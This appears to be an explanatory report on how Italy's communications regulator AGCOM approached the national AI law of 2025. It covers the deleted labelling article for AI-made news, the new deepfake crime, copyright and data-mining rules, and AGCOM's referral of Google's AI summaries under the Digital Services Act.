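# AGCOM and Italy's AI law: labelling, deepfakes, copyright and oversight

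## The bill, the regulator and the May 2025 hearing

The Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni (AGCOM) is Italy's independent regulator for telecommunications, broadcasting, postal services and online platforms, and has some powers over online copyright. From May 2024 to September 2025 the Italian Parliament examined a government bill on artificial intelligence, numbered S. 1146 in the Senate and C. 2316 in the Chamber of Deputies, which became Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025. AGCOM set out its position most fully in a text that its president, Giacomo Lasorella, presented to two committees of the Chamber on 6 May 2025. The text covered the labelling of AI-made content and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic), copyright, and AGCOM's place among the authorities that would apply the new rules. By then the bill no longer contained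 an article that would have given AGCOM powers over labelling, and it assigned AI supervision to two government agencies, AgID for digital matters and ACN for cybersecurity.

### AGCOM before the bill

Parliament set up AGCOM in 1997 as a "convergent" regulator, responsible for both networks and the content they carry. A president and four commissioners form its governing council. The companies it regulates fund it, rather than the state budget, through nine contributions, each for particular functions. *Relazione annuale 2024 sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro* (Lasorella, 2024) warned Parliament in July 2024 that this arrangement could leave AGCOM without money for any activity that no contribution expressly covers. A new AI task would probably have had the same problem unless Parliament attached funds to it.

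Before joining AGCOM, Lasorella had worked for more than thirty years as an official of the Chamber, as he recalled in the regulator's *Relazione annuale* (2021). He also chaired ERGA, the group of European audiovisual regulators, for over two years. In his summer 2025 speech, *Relazione annuale 2025 sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro*, Lasorella (2025) said AGCOM had two tasks. It had to help the traditional sectors through the digital transition while protecting users' rights, and help regulate the new digital services while favouring their growth. He also reported that 52.4% of Italians now used the internet to keep informed, while 46.5% of adults used television, down from 67.4% in 2019. This shift helps explain why a regulator with roots in broadcasting should care about AI-made news.

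Several of AGCOM's powers already covered content that AI systems can produce. The audiovisual media code (Legislative Decree 208/2021, or TUSMA) applies to broadcasters, on-demand services and video-sharing platforms, and AGCOM uses it to check whether any company holds a position harmful to media pluralism. The guidelines it adopted in March 2024 specify what it measures, including revenue, the reach of a company's news content, its links with neighbouring markets and its control of data. AGCOM also polices political airtime during election campaigns. For the European elections of June 2024, it weighted speaking time by the audience of each time slot, so a minute in prime time counted for more than one in the middle of the night.

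In urgent cases, AGCOM can restrict particular videos aimed at the Italian public on video-sharing platforms, even if the platform is based in another EU member state. The grounds include harm to minors, incitement to hatred and offence to human dignity. In March 2024, for instance, AGCOM opened proceedings over videos of a social media dare called the "Hot Chip challenge". It closed the TikTok case after the platform took down the clips AGCOM had identified, and it issued a removal order against Google, which owns YouTube.

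AGCOM both arbitrates copyright disputes and enforces copyright. When a newspaper publisher and an online platform cannot agree on what the platform should pay to use journalistic content, either can ask AGCOM to set "fair compensation". AGCOM had received eleven such applications and decided three by November 2024, according to *Audizione del Presidente dell'Agcom, Giacomo Lasorella, sulla situazione attuale* (Lasorella, 2024). Meanwhile, an Italian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the scheme was compatible with European law. AGCOM also runs Piracy Shield, an automated system for blocking illegal streams of live sport. Lasorella told Parliament that it led to the blocking of 18,879 domain names and 4,006 IP addresses between 1 February and 26 May 2024.

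AGCOM could use these powers whether a person or a machine had made the content, for example to act against a dangerous video or an unlicensed stream. But the audiovisual media code had no specific rule on AI-made content, such as a duty to tell viewers that what they were watching was AI-generated.

AGCOM's most recent role came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which requires each member state to name a Digital Services Coordinator. This national authority oversees the regulation and represents the country on the European board of coordinators. Italy chose AGCOM in Article 15 of Decree-Law 123/2023, which Parliament converted into Law 159/2023, and AGCOM took up the role in 2024.

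### Services and systems: the DSA and the AI Act

The DSA sets duties for online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. Intermediaries are still generally not liable for what their users post and have no general duty to monitor it, but the DSA adds obligations that grow with the size of the service. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU must assess the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to public debate and elections, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the DSA, but only the Commission can enforce these risk duties. AGCOM, as Italy's coordinator, therefore has limited direct power over the largest companies.

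The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or hiring, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Among other transparency duties, Article 50 requires those who use an AI system to create a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial.

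At the May 2025 hearing, Lasorella said that the DSA governs how services are provided, while the AI Act governs how systems are designed. AssoSoftware's *Audizione del 6 maggio 2025* (2025), a summary of the session by the software industry's trade association, reports that he called the two regulations complementary and closely linked. The distinction is useful but not absolute, and Lasorella did not treat it as absolute. If a synthetic video of a politician circulates on a social network, the AI Act applies to the system that generated the video and to whoever used it to make the clip, while the DSA applies to the platform that spreads it. The same video therefore falls under two bodies of law and, in Italy, potentially two sets of authorities. AGCOM's case for a say in the national law started from this overlap.

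### The bill's path through Parliament

The Prime Minister, Giorgia Meloni, and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, sponsored the bill, which reached the Senate on 20 May 2024. It consisted mainly of principles for the use of AI, rules for particular sectors such as health care, and powers for the government to legislate further by decree. Under Article 3(5), which both chambers approved in the same words, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those of the AI Act.

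The Senate's first reading of the bill took ten months. On 4 November 2024, while the bill was in committee, the European Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, a formal step in the procedure by which member states notify it of draft technical rules. The opinion concerned Article 23, on labelling AI-made content, among other provisions, according to Burelli (2025), an EU law scholar at the University of Milan. The two committees in charge sent their own version to the floor on 19 March 2025 (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), and the full Senate passed the bill the next day.

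The Chamber began examining the bill on 16 April, according to the committee record of the Camera dei deputati (2025). AGCOM appeared on 6 May. The Chamber approved the bill with amendments on 25 June. The vote was 136 to 94 with 5 abstentions, according to *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier by Partito Democratico, the main opposition party, which voted against the bill. Both houses of Parliament must approve an identical text, so the amended bill went back to the Senate on 26 June. The Senate gave its final approval on 17 September (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). The law is dated 23 September and has been in force since 10 October 2025 (Parlamento italiano, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025).

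Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which prints the Senate and Chamber versions side by side, shows that the Chamber made substantive amendments. The deputies deleted a requirement to install AI systems for public-sector use on servers in Italy, and added to the general principles a sentence protecting the freedom of democratic debate from unlawful interference. That sentence covers a traditional concern of AGCOM but names no authority to enforce it. Similarly, Article 4, which the deputies left unchanged, provides that the use of AI in news must not prejudice the freedom and pluralism of the media or the objectivity, completeness and impartiality of information.

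### What AGCOM said in 2024

AGCOM's only public comment on the bill during the Senate stage appears to be a few paragraphs at the end of the annual report that Lasorella gave on 18 July 2024, two months after the government had presented its text. He said that the bill touched several of AGCOM's areas of competence and that these would be examined closely during the parliamentary debate. For media content alone, he mentioned the protection of minors and users, copyright, and the fight against disinformation and the manipulation of public debate. He then offered AGCOM's help where the AI Act overlaps with sector rules, "beyond the specific role" that others might wish to reserve for it under the Act.

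He proposed no amendment and criticised no article, plausibly because the government's original text still contained the labelling provisions, which gave AGCOM a role of its own. AGCOM's grievance arose only when those provisions were removed. But in the speech, ten months before the hearing, he had already raised two of AGCOM's later themes, copyright and the overlap between the AI Act and sector rules, and had struck the same modest tone about its role.

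AGCOM had also prepared by setting up a committee of high-level experts, under decision 11/24/CONS, to advise it on what AI systems meant for its areas of responsibility and what role it might take. The committee continued working after the law took effect, and AGCOM published its 2026 report, which includes a chapter on AGCOM's powers where the DSA and the AI Act intersect.

Lasorella made a second appearance in 2024 on 12 November, eight days after the Commission's opinion, when he spoke to the Chamber's Culture Committee about the crisis of the newspaper industry. He described generative AI as apparently able to select and produce news content in place of people, and raised concerns about whether the content is genuine and about the effects on pluralism, freedom of information and journalists' jobs. He did not connect these concerns to the bill or ask the committee for anything on AI,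 although they are reasons why a media regulator might want powers over AI-made content.

### The hearing of 6 May 2025

Lasorella spoke before the joint committees IX (Transport, Posts and Telecommunications) and X (Productive Activities, Trade and Tourism). Camera dei deputati's *Commissioni riunite* (2025), the official record, lists an informal hearing from 12.15 to 12.40, a slot that included questions, but does not report what anyone said. It was the fourth of eight sessions that day. The committees also heard the main trade union confederations, a cybersecurity training company, a health data company, two academics, an automotive research centre, a group campaigning on AI and creative work (heard jointly with Hewlett Packard Enterprise), and representatives of a university computing consortium and the Politecnico di Milano.

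Two written accounts fill the gap in the official record. AGCOM's own text is the authority's considered position and the better guide to what it asked for. AssoSoftware's summary is an outsider's note of the oral session, useful mainly because it includes the exchange with deputies. It shows signs of haste, such as misspelling BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, as "PEREC". According to the summary, Lasorella said that the DSA requires the flagging of AI content in every instrument, but the regulation only lists the marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks. The error may be Lasorella's or the note-taker's, but either way the summary is a poor basis for precise points of law.

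The two accounts agree on AGCOM's general stance. Lasorella argued that AI affects matters for which AGCOM is already largely responsible, so the law should connect the new supervisory arrangements with the existing ones and specify AGCOM's powers more clearly. He did not claim a general competence over AI, but he applied this argument beyond media and copyright. According to AssoSoftware, he pointed out that the AI Act treats AI components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and that monitoring the effects of AI on electronic communications is part of AGCOM's regulatory work.

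In the written text, Lasorella presented AGCOM's requests as "minimum observations", offered late in the legislative process. They came nearly a year after the bill reached Parliament and almost seven weeks after the Senate had voted. Any change would send the bill back to the Senate for another reading, a common reason for a majority to resist amendments. The Chamber did amend the bill and the extra reading took place, so lateness alone cannot explain what happened to AGCOM's requests. It does help explain their form, because an authority that arrives at the second reading, after the first chamber has settled the main choices, is more likely to obtain a clarification or an added name than a new system of supervision.

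Lasorella was just as restrained in answering the deputies. Emma Pavanelli of the Five Star Movement asked how to secure more pluralism in the use of AI and how to protect citizens, including minors. Lasorella pointed to digital literacy and to European law, specifically the risk-reduction duties of the DSA and the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation on the independence and plurality of the media. Alessandro Colucci of the centrist party Noi Moderati asked the more awkward question of whether entrusting supervision to AgID and ACN sufficiently guaranteed independence and impartiality, given how deeply AI affects people's fundamental rights. Lasorella did not use the question to criticise the government's choice. According to AssoSoftware, he replied that the assessment was not his to make and involved balancing several considerations. He added only that, in AGCOM's experience with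 online piracy, building a new structure for new tasks is a great challenge.

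## Labelling and deepfakes: the powers AGCOM was to receive and lost

AGCOM's main complaint in May 2025 concerned Article 23 of the government's original bill, on identifying text, photographs, video and radio content made with AI. The article would have amended the audiovisual media code, which AGCOM already enforces, so the new duties would have needed no new authority. The Senate's March 2025 printing of the bill shows the article's full text, with "Soppresso" (deleted) in the opposite column.

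### What Article 23 contained

The bill's article first proposed a small change to Article 6 of the code, which forbids broadcasters to use methods and techniques that manipulate news content in a way viewers cannot recognise. The change would have specified that these include AI systems. Since the ban already covers techniques of any kind, this would mainly have clarified the existing rule. AGCOM can still enforce the ban against a channel that doctors its footage with AI.

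The main new provision was Article 40-bis, which covered news content distributed by television, radio and on-demand services on any platform. It applied if AI had generated the content entirely or altered it, even partly, so that it presented fictitious facts as real. Such content had to carry a clearly visible sign with the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, which could be a watermark. Audio needed a spoken announcement or another technology that let listeners recognise it. The sign had to appear at the beginning and end of both the broadcast and the item, and after every advertising break.

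The duty to add the sign fell on the author of the content or, if different, the holder of its economic rights. That would usually have been the channel itself for a report it had produced. But the person responsible for labelling a clip taken from the internet might have been untraceable, and the article did not expressly require the broadcaster to label it in their place.

Works and programmes that were clearly creative, satirical, artistic or fictional needed no sign, though other people's rights and freedoms remained protected. The Partito Democratico senator Lorenzo Basso wanted to require the sign on fictional works too. According to Senato della Repubblica's *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite* (2024), the record of the two committees in charge, he argued that AI content that looks real can be dangerous, especially for minors, who are more likely to imitate it. The rapporteurs, the two senators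 who steered the bill through committee, opposed his amendment.

Video-sharing platforms received two duties under Article 42 of the code. They had to protect the general public from AI-made or AI-altered news content that presented false facts as real. They also had to give uploaders a way to declare that a video contained AI material, if the uploaders knew this or could reasonably be presumed to know it. The bill did not expressly require platforms to check these declarations.

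The bill added breaches of Article 40-bis to the violations for which AGCOM can impose fines. The new penalty clause did not mention the platform duties, whose enforcement would have depended on sanctions already in the code. AGCOM was also to promote codes of conduct with broadcasters and platforms. Lasorella's text for the hearing describes an AGCOM regulation that would have set out the details, but the government's article does not provide for one. The article also did not amend Article 41 of the code, which sets out the grounds on which AGCOM can restrict individual videos in urgent cases. AGCOM therefore lost a labelling rule and the power to fine those who broke it, but the bill had never offered it a power to take down deepfakes.

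### The deletion in the Senate

The second version of amendment 23.1, which removed the article, read in full "Sopprimere l'articolo" ("Delete the article"). Silvia Fregolent and Daniela Sbrollini of Italia Viva, a small centrist opposition party, signed it. The chair announced it on 11 March 2025. At that sitting the rapporteur, Tilde Minasi of the governing Lega party, opposed the other amendments to Article 23 or asked their sponsors to withdraw them, but reserved her opinion on this one. The budget committee raised no objection. The committees probably approved the deletion on 18 March, since by the next morning they were voting on amendments to Articles 24 and 25. The text they sent to the floor on 19 March no longer contained the article.

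No reason for the deletion appears in the record of the committee sittings on 11 and 12 March and the morning of 19 March, and the rapporteurs did not offer one when the floor debate opened that afternoon. According to the transcript published by the Senato della Repubblica, Minasi and her colleague Gianni Rosa, of the Prime Minister's party, Fratelli d'Italia, went through the bill article by article without mentioning that one had been deleted. Rosa presented the copyright article, which had taken the deleted article's number, 23. He said the bill was in "complete harmony" with the European regulation on AI.

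The likeliest explanation, judging by the surrounding amendments, is that the labelling article would have imposed obligations beyond those of the AI Act. On 11 March Minasi proposed rewording two amendments to Article 3, and their sponsors accepted. Both reworded versions contained the clause that became Article 3(5), which rules out such obligations. Basso and three party colleagues signed one of the amendments. Fregolent and Sbrollini, the two senators who had asked for the labelling article to be removed, signed the other with their colleague Enrico Borghi.

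The rapporteurs also replaced a general reference to EU law in Article 1 with a reference to the AI Act, and *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) still requires the whole law to be interpreted and applied in conformity with that Act. In November 2024, the month the Commission's detailed opinion arrived, Basso said his group wanted to align several articles with the European regulation, as many witnesses had urged. This suggests that the senators dropped the article to avoid having a national rule alongside the European one, although none of them gave that reason in these sittings.

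### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt. Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

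Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, must clearly disclose that any deepfake image, sound or video they produce is artificial, no later than when the audience first sees or hears it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The duty does not apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

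The duty is narrower for written text. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A footnote in Lasorella's text for the hearing refers to this exception. The gap it leaves in EU law is limited to text. A newspaper need not label AI-written articles or news summaries that an editor has checked, but a newsroom that makes a deepfake video must disclose it even if an editor has checked every frame.

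The duties on deployers have applied since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market before that date. Their providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. In Italy, ACN enforces these rules.

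### Duplication or gap

The case for deletion is strongest for video that a broadcaster makes itself. A channel that used AI to fabricate footage of a minister would have had to disclose this under Article 50 and also add the letters "IA" at the prescribed moments under Article 40-bis. Two authorities could have penalised the same omission. The two rules also differed on satire. The Italian article waived the label entirely, while the AI Act requires a lighter form of disclosure, so a satirical programme could have followed the Italian rule and still broken the European one.

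The AI Act aims, among other things, to stop member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. Burelli, who examined the bill for conflicts with the Act, also noted that under the notification procedure a state must wait three months after the Commission receives a draft technical rule before adopting it. Assuming Italy had sent the bill in the summer of 2024, she estimated that Parliament could not adopt it before about December. The Senate voted well after that, in March 2025, but keeping an article on which the Commission had formally commented would have invited a dispute.

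Lasorella saw the deletion as a step back that EU law only partly makes up for. The AI Act gives his view some support. Under Article 50(6), the duties on deepfakes and AI-written text do not affect other transparency obligations that national law imposes on deployers, so Italy could, at least in principle, have kept a labelling rule for broadcasters that use AI. In July 2024, when Article 23 was still in the bill, the Senate's constitutional affairs committee also found that the bill did not overlap with the European regulation but accompanied it in areas that belong to national law.

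The remaining obstacle is Article 3(5), which was Parliament's own choice. The Chamber's committee on legislation singled out the clause when it examined how clearly the bill was drafted (Camera dei Deputati). The clause refers to obligations for AI systems and models, so AGCOM could argue, using Lasorella's distinction between services and systems, that a label on a television programme regulates the service. A later law can also depart from the clause, because it is part of an ordinary law.

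Law 132/2025 took effect in October 2025 and Article 50 almost ten months later. Because of the deletion, no general rule required Italian broadcasters to label AI-made news in between. In September 2025, just after Parliament passed the law, deputies from Noi Moderati (2025), a party in the governing majority, introduced a bill to fill the gap. The bill, led by Mara Carfagna, described the new law as a first step and argued that operators should promptly be required to flag content made with generative AI.

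The case for deleting Article 40-bis has been stronger since August 2026, because Article 50 now covers most of what it would have required for a broadcaster's own deepfakes. Article 50 does less about people who share a deepfake that someone else made, since they have not used the AI system and so are not deployers, and it leaves out private individuals. Article 40-bis would have reached some of these people through the platforms' upload tool, but only if they answered honestly.

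### The deepfake crime

The senators who removed the labelling rule kept a new offence, Article 612-quater of the criminal code. It sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading, without consent, images, video or voices of that person that AI has falsified or altered. The material must also be likely to deceive others about its authenticity. The offence does not cover written text, or a deepfake that its maker keeps private. A prominent label would often defeat the charge, because viewers would no longer be likely to take the video for genuine.

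Prosecutors can normally act only if the victim files a complaint. They can proceed without one if the offence is connected with another that needs no complaint, if the victim is incapable because of age or infirmity, or if the victim is a public authority and the offence relates to its functions.

The law also raised the penalty under Article 294 of the criminal code, which covers deceiving citizens in the exercise of their political rights, to between two and six years if the deception uses AI. The government had proposed only an unspecified increase. The committees dropped the specific increases the government had wanted for AI-assisted impersonation, fraud and money laundering, though a general aggravating circumstance for crimes committed with AI remained. Basso objected to using criminal measures at all. The Senate's justice committee had suggested taking the criminal provisions out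 of the bill and studying them separately, but the majority kept the deepfake offence as the government had written it.

### A false video of a candidate

Suppose an anonymous account posts an unlabelled, entirely AI-generated video on a large social network a week before a regional election. In the video, a candidate appears to admit taking bribes. Two days later, a local television channel shows an extract as if it were real.

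Under the deleted article, AGCOM could have used Article 40-bis once the channel broadcast the clip. But the duty to label lay with the clip's unknown author. A case against the channel would have been easier under the older ban on unrecognisable manipulation, but only if the channel had used the technique itself. The social network would have had to ask the uploader whether the clip involved AI only if the network came under Italian jurisdiction, and many of the largest services do not. An uploader who set out to deceive would have answered no. AGCOM could have ordered the video's removal only on the existing urgent grounds, such as incitement to hatred or offence to human dignity, and a false confession to bribery does not obviously fit any of them.

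AGCOM still has its powers over the channel and its urgent grounds for restricting videos, but it has lost the "IA" label and the fine attached to it. ACN can pursue whoever made the clip if they acted professionally, for instance as a consultant to a rival campaign. A supporter who made it at home would not count as a deployer.

The prosecutor can open an investigation under Article 612-quater if the candidate complains, and perhaps without a complaint if, for example, the candidate is a sitting regional president and the false confession concerns official duties. Article 294 may also apply, although it would be hard to prove that the video made anyone vote against their own will. Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea*, an opinion piece, objects that a trial would start months after the polls had closed. A conviction would come too late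 to affect the vote, but a judge can order the preventive seizure of online material during an investigation, and prosecutors can act before the judge does in urgent cases. Such an order might still not take effect in time on a platform based abroad.

The platform can act fastest. Under the DSA, the candidate can report the video as illegal content, and the platform must decide on the report promptly and carefully. Even if nobody ever stands trial, the new crime gives the platform a clear basis in Italian law for treating the video as illegal. The DSA's risk duties may also call for very large platforms to mark deepfakes and give users a tool to flag them. The Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 recommend that these platforms label AI-generated content, set up an incident response procedure for the campaign period and work with national authorities. AGCOM, as Italy's Digital Services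 Coordinator, serves as a point of contact for the platforms and a channel to the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission, not AGCOM, enforces the risk duties behind them.

### The Ascani bill

No Italian administrative authority can therefore order the removal of the video simply because it is a deceptive deepfake of a candidate. Creatori di Futuro would give that role to AGCOM, with the power to order the removal of false content within 24 hours. Bill C. 2212, by the Partito Democratico deputy Anna Ascani, would similarly give AGCOM powers to enforce labelling and to block AI-made election content. Judging by its number, she introduced it before the government's bill reached the Chamber, but debate on it continued after Law 132/2025 assigned AI supervision to AgID and ACN.

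That assignment is now one of the main arguments against the bill. The committee's objections, in a text published by Deputati PD, the party's group in the Chamber, include a risk that AGCOM's powers would conflict with those of the two agencies and of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. A technical criticism is that the bill refers to "internationally recognised, open and interoperable" standards without naming them. This leaves later rules and industry practice to settle the extent of duties that affect fundamental rights. The bill also does not mention the European standards bodies on which the AI Act relies, so Italian labels could be incompatible with European ones.

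The objection about overlapping powers is persuasive on labelling, where ACN now enforces a European rule on much the same subject. It is weaker against the blocking power, since the AI Act does not authorise ACN or the AI Office to remove an individual post from a social network. Speed makes blocking attractive but also creates the harder problem, because AGCOM would have a day to decide whether a political video was false. If it made a mistake in the last days of a campaign, voters might not see the video again until after the election.

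## Copyright: what AGCOM said and who enforces the rules

AGCOM had fewer objections to the bill on copyright than on labelling. In his text for the May 2025 hearing, Lasorella broadly accepted the bill's balance between creators and AI developers, and asked mainly for clarification. The law does not put any administrative authority in charge of applying its copyright rules, which leaves that work to judges and prosecutors. AGCOM acts through older powers that mostly concern the press.

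### Human works and data mining

Article 25, printed in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), amends Italy's 1941 copyright law in two places. It adds the word "human" to the opening definition, so that copyright covers creative works of the human intellect. Works made with the help of AI tools also qualify, provided they result from the author's intellectual work. A novelist who uses a chatbot to tidy up dialogue keeps the copyright in the novel, but someone who asks for a sonnet about Rome and publishes the answer unaltered probably has no copyright in it.

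The other change is a new Article 70-septies on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works to extract information. It permits mining through AI models and systems, including generative ones, if the user has lawful access to the material and complies with two exceptions that Italy adopted in 2021 to implement the EU copyright directive. Article 70-ter allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Article 70-quater allows anyone, including companies, to mine works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the use (the opt-out).

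Article 70-septies therefore makes explicit that the existing exceptions extend to AI, a point many rights holders disputed. It creates no new exception. It refers to mining "through" AI models and never mentions training them, although the debate over the article was almost entirely about training.

Article 26(3) adds a related crime to Article 171 of the copyright law. It covers anyone who copies or extracts text or data from works online or in databases in breach of Articles 70-ter and 70-quater, with or without AI. The ordinary penalty under Article 171 is a fine, and the prosecutor must prove intent. A developer that knowingly ignored an opt-out could be guilty, but probably not if its software misread an opt-out that was badly formatted.

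### What AGCOM found unclear

Lasorella asked how much human contribution a work needs, how anyone would verify that contribution, and how opt-outs would work for AI training. He offered AGCOM's experience in online copyright to help answer these questions. Article 25 as enacted does not settle any of them.

Italian judges will have to decide whether writing a detailed prompt, picking one image out of fifty or rewriting a generated text is enough human contribution for copyright. They can draw on the EU Court of Justice, which has long required an author to make free and creative choices. When a rights holder asks AGCOM to act against an illegal copy online, the other side could now reply that a machine made the work and that nobody owns it. AGCOM would then have to judge authorship from drafts, prompts or editing records, in a procedure meant to be quick.

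The law does not specify where a publisher should put its opt-out notice, whether a notice on its own website covers copies elsewhere, or what happens to works that a developer copied before the notice appeared. A year after the hearing, AGCOM still had no general answer. Its *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS*, which its council adopted on 27 May 2026, says compliance with opt-outs should be assessed case by case. It also notes that the European Commission has started a feasibility study for a central register of opt-outs.

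Lasorella's text also said that the government's original bill gave AGCOM tasks on copyright, but the bill's copyright article does not support this. It made the same two kinds of change to the 1941 law and gave AGCOM no tasks. AGCOM's new tasks were all in the neighbouring article on labelling. The two articles shared a chapter on the protection of users and copyright, which may explain the mistake. The chapter keeps that title in the law, although the copyright article is now the only one in it.

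### Which courts decide

Lasorella also commented on Article 16 of the bill, which concerns training data, and Article 17, which concerns the courts. The articles cover different disputes, and only Article 17 has an immediate effect.

Article 16 allows the government to legislate by decree on the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods to train AI systems. Any decree must set out the rights and duties of those who want to use them, provide for damages, injunctions and penalties, and send disputes under the new rules to the specialised business sections of the courts. It cannot add to the AI Act's obligations in the areas the Act covers.

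The government had until 10 October 2026, twelve months after the law took effect, to act, with a possible extension of sixty days. It sent Parliament two draft AI decrees that summer. *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026) deals with police use of AI and with criminal and civil liability. The other draft, which the Senate received on 3 July (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), covers the powers of the national AI authorities and the use of AI in education and training. Both rest on Article 24 of the law, and no decree under Article 16 appears to have followed. The business sections therefore have no special Italian rules on training data to apply for now, but they already hear ordinary copyright cases, including any over AI training.

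Article 17 amends the code of civil procedure so that cases about the functioning of an AI system go to the ordinary tribunal rather than a justice of the peace, whatever their value. This rule would cover a claim by a customer whose AI-run heating system failed. A publisher's suit over copied articles concerns the copying rather than how the system functions, so it would normally go to a business section. Business sections are divisions of certain tribunals, which should limit disputes over where a case belongs. Neither article gives AGCOM a role in deciding such cases.

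### Opting out or getting paid

Many rights holders objected to the opt-out itself. After its own hearing on 7 May, the record industry's association sent the deputies proposals that included deleting Article 70-septies (FIMI, 2025). Four associations of film and television authors wanted Article 25 to rule out unauthorised use of their material unequivocally, according to Cinemaitaliano.info's *AIDAC, 100A, ANAC e WGI* (2025).

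In a statement issued days before the law took effect, the broadcasters' association CRTV (2025) made the most specific case, arguing that an opt-out does not reveal which works developers have used, provide payment for that use or protect against anticompetitive uses. It called for an end to using other people's works without consent and payment to make products with a market value.

The criticism about transparency is the hardest to answer. An opt-out is valuable if a publisher can detect a breach, or if developers would rather buy a licence than risk a breach. A broadcaster that cannot see what a model was trained on can do little to enforce its opt-out or set a price. But deleting Article 70-septies would not have introduced a system of prior consent, which would have required a change in European law. The EU directive requires every member state to allow text and data mining subject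 to an opt-out, so the two older exceptions would have remained, along with the argument over whether they cover generative AI.

Technology firms wanted no duties beyond those of EU law. A developer can train one model for the whole European market, and a separate Italian licensing duty would add to its costs or encourage it to train elsewhere, which would be harder for smaller Italian companies. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Parliament largely accepted the firms' position in the general clause against additional obligations and the similar limit in Article 16. But the summary need not be detailed enough for a particular newspaper to find out whether its articles were used.

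In October 2026 the associations of newspaper publishers (FIEG), book publishers (AIE) and broadcasters jointly called for copyright protection and for the same rules to apply to large technology companies, as Spot and Web's *Editori, radio e TV fanno fronte comune* (2026) reported. They put their industries' combined value at €13.2 billion. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing, said that content used by AI should be paid for, according to Italpress' *Editoria, stop allo strapotere dei colossi tecnologici* (2026). His position is closer to the broadcasters' than anything in the law his government had sponsored a year earlier.

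### Fair compensation and the Meta ruling

AGCOM's strongest copyright power in this field is to set fair compensation for press publishers. This power predates the AI law and rests on Article 43-bis of the copyright law, which gives publishers the exclusive right to authorise or forbid the online use of their publications by digital services. AGCOM adopted its criteria for the compensation in January 2023. A challenge by Meta led an Italian court to refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-797/23).

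The Court of Justice ruled on 12 May 2026 that the Italian rules are compatible with EU law. As Lasorella described it in his annual speech to Parliament that July, the judgment upholds publishers' right to fair compensation and the power of an independent authority to set it. It also upholds three duties on platforms that use or intend to use journalistic content. They must open negotiations with publishers, must not reduce the visibility of the publishers' content in search results during talks, and must hand over the information needed to calculate the payment. The Court considered these duties a fair balance between the freedom to do business and intellectual property, and a way to preserve media pluralism.

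The duty to hand over information matters most for AI because it addresses the complaint broadcasters made about the opt-out. A publisher negotiating under Article 43-bis can find out how a platform uses its articles. Article 70-septies contains no similar duty for works used in training.

AGCOM kept deciding cases while it waited for the ruling, and completed several in the year before the speech. The ruling put the system on firmer legal ground, and Lasorella called the balance the Court had approved a probable "starting point" for defining rights and powers over the use of journalism by generative AI. This suggests he expected further rules, or at least further interpretation, before AGCOM could confidently set a price for an AI answer.

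### The request about Google's AI answers

On 29 April 2026, two weeks before the ruling, AGCOM asked the European Commission in Decision 104/26/CONS to examine two Google services, following a complaint from FIEG. AI Overviews places an AI-written summary above the search results, and AI Mode lets users search by conversation. AGCOM made the request under Article 65 of the DSA, which lets a national coordinator refer a suspected breach by a very large platform or search engine to the Commission.

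AGCOM's argument was about pluralism more than copyright. Lasorella said in July that AI summaries made without adequate consent and payment reduce traffic to newspaper sites, and that this may amount to a systemic risk to pluralism under the DSA. He added that replacing a list of sources with a single answer can itself reduce the range of voices in public debate. In its May decision, AGCOM observed that readers tend to treat the answer as final and not click on the sources beside it, so publishers lose visits that used to bring in money. Italian newspapers can hardly afford to lose this income, as their print circulation fell by 9.3% in 2025, to 1.2 million copies a day, and their revenue fell by 7.9%.

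The systemic-risk argument has an advantage over a copyright claim because it does not require proof that a particular summary copied a particular article. It does require evidence that the summaries cause the fall in traffic, and newspaper sales were declining long before Google introduced the summaries. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, made a similar request after German publishers complained, so regulators in two large member states have raised the question with the Commission.

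The Commission does not appear to have answered AGCOM publicly. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million over its search service, but under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of the largest platforms. The findings leave out AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

### The technical table

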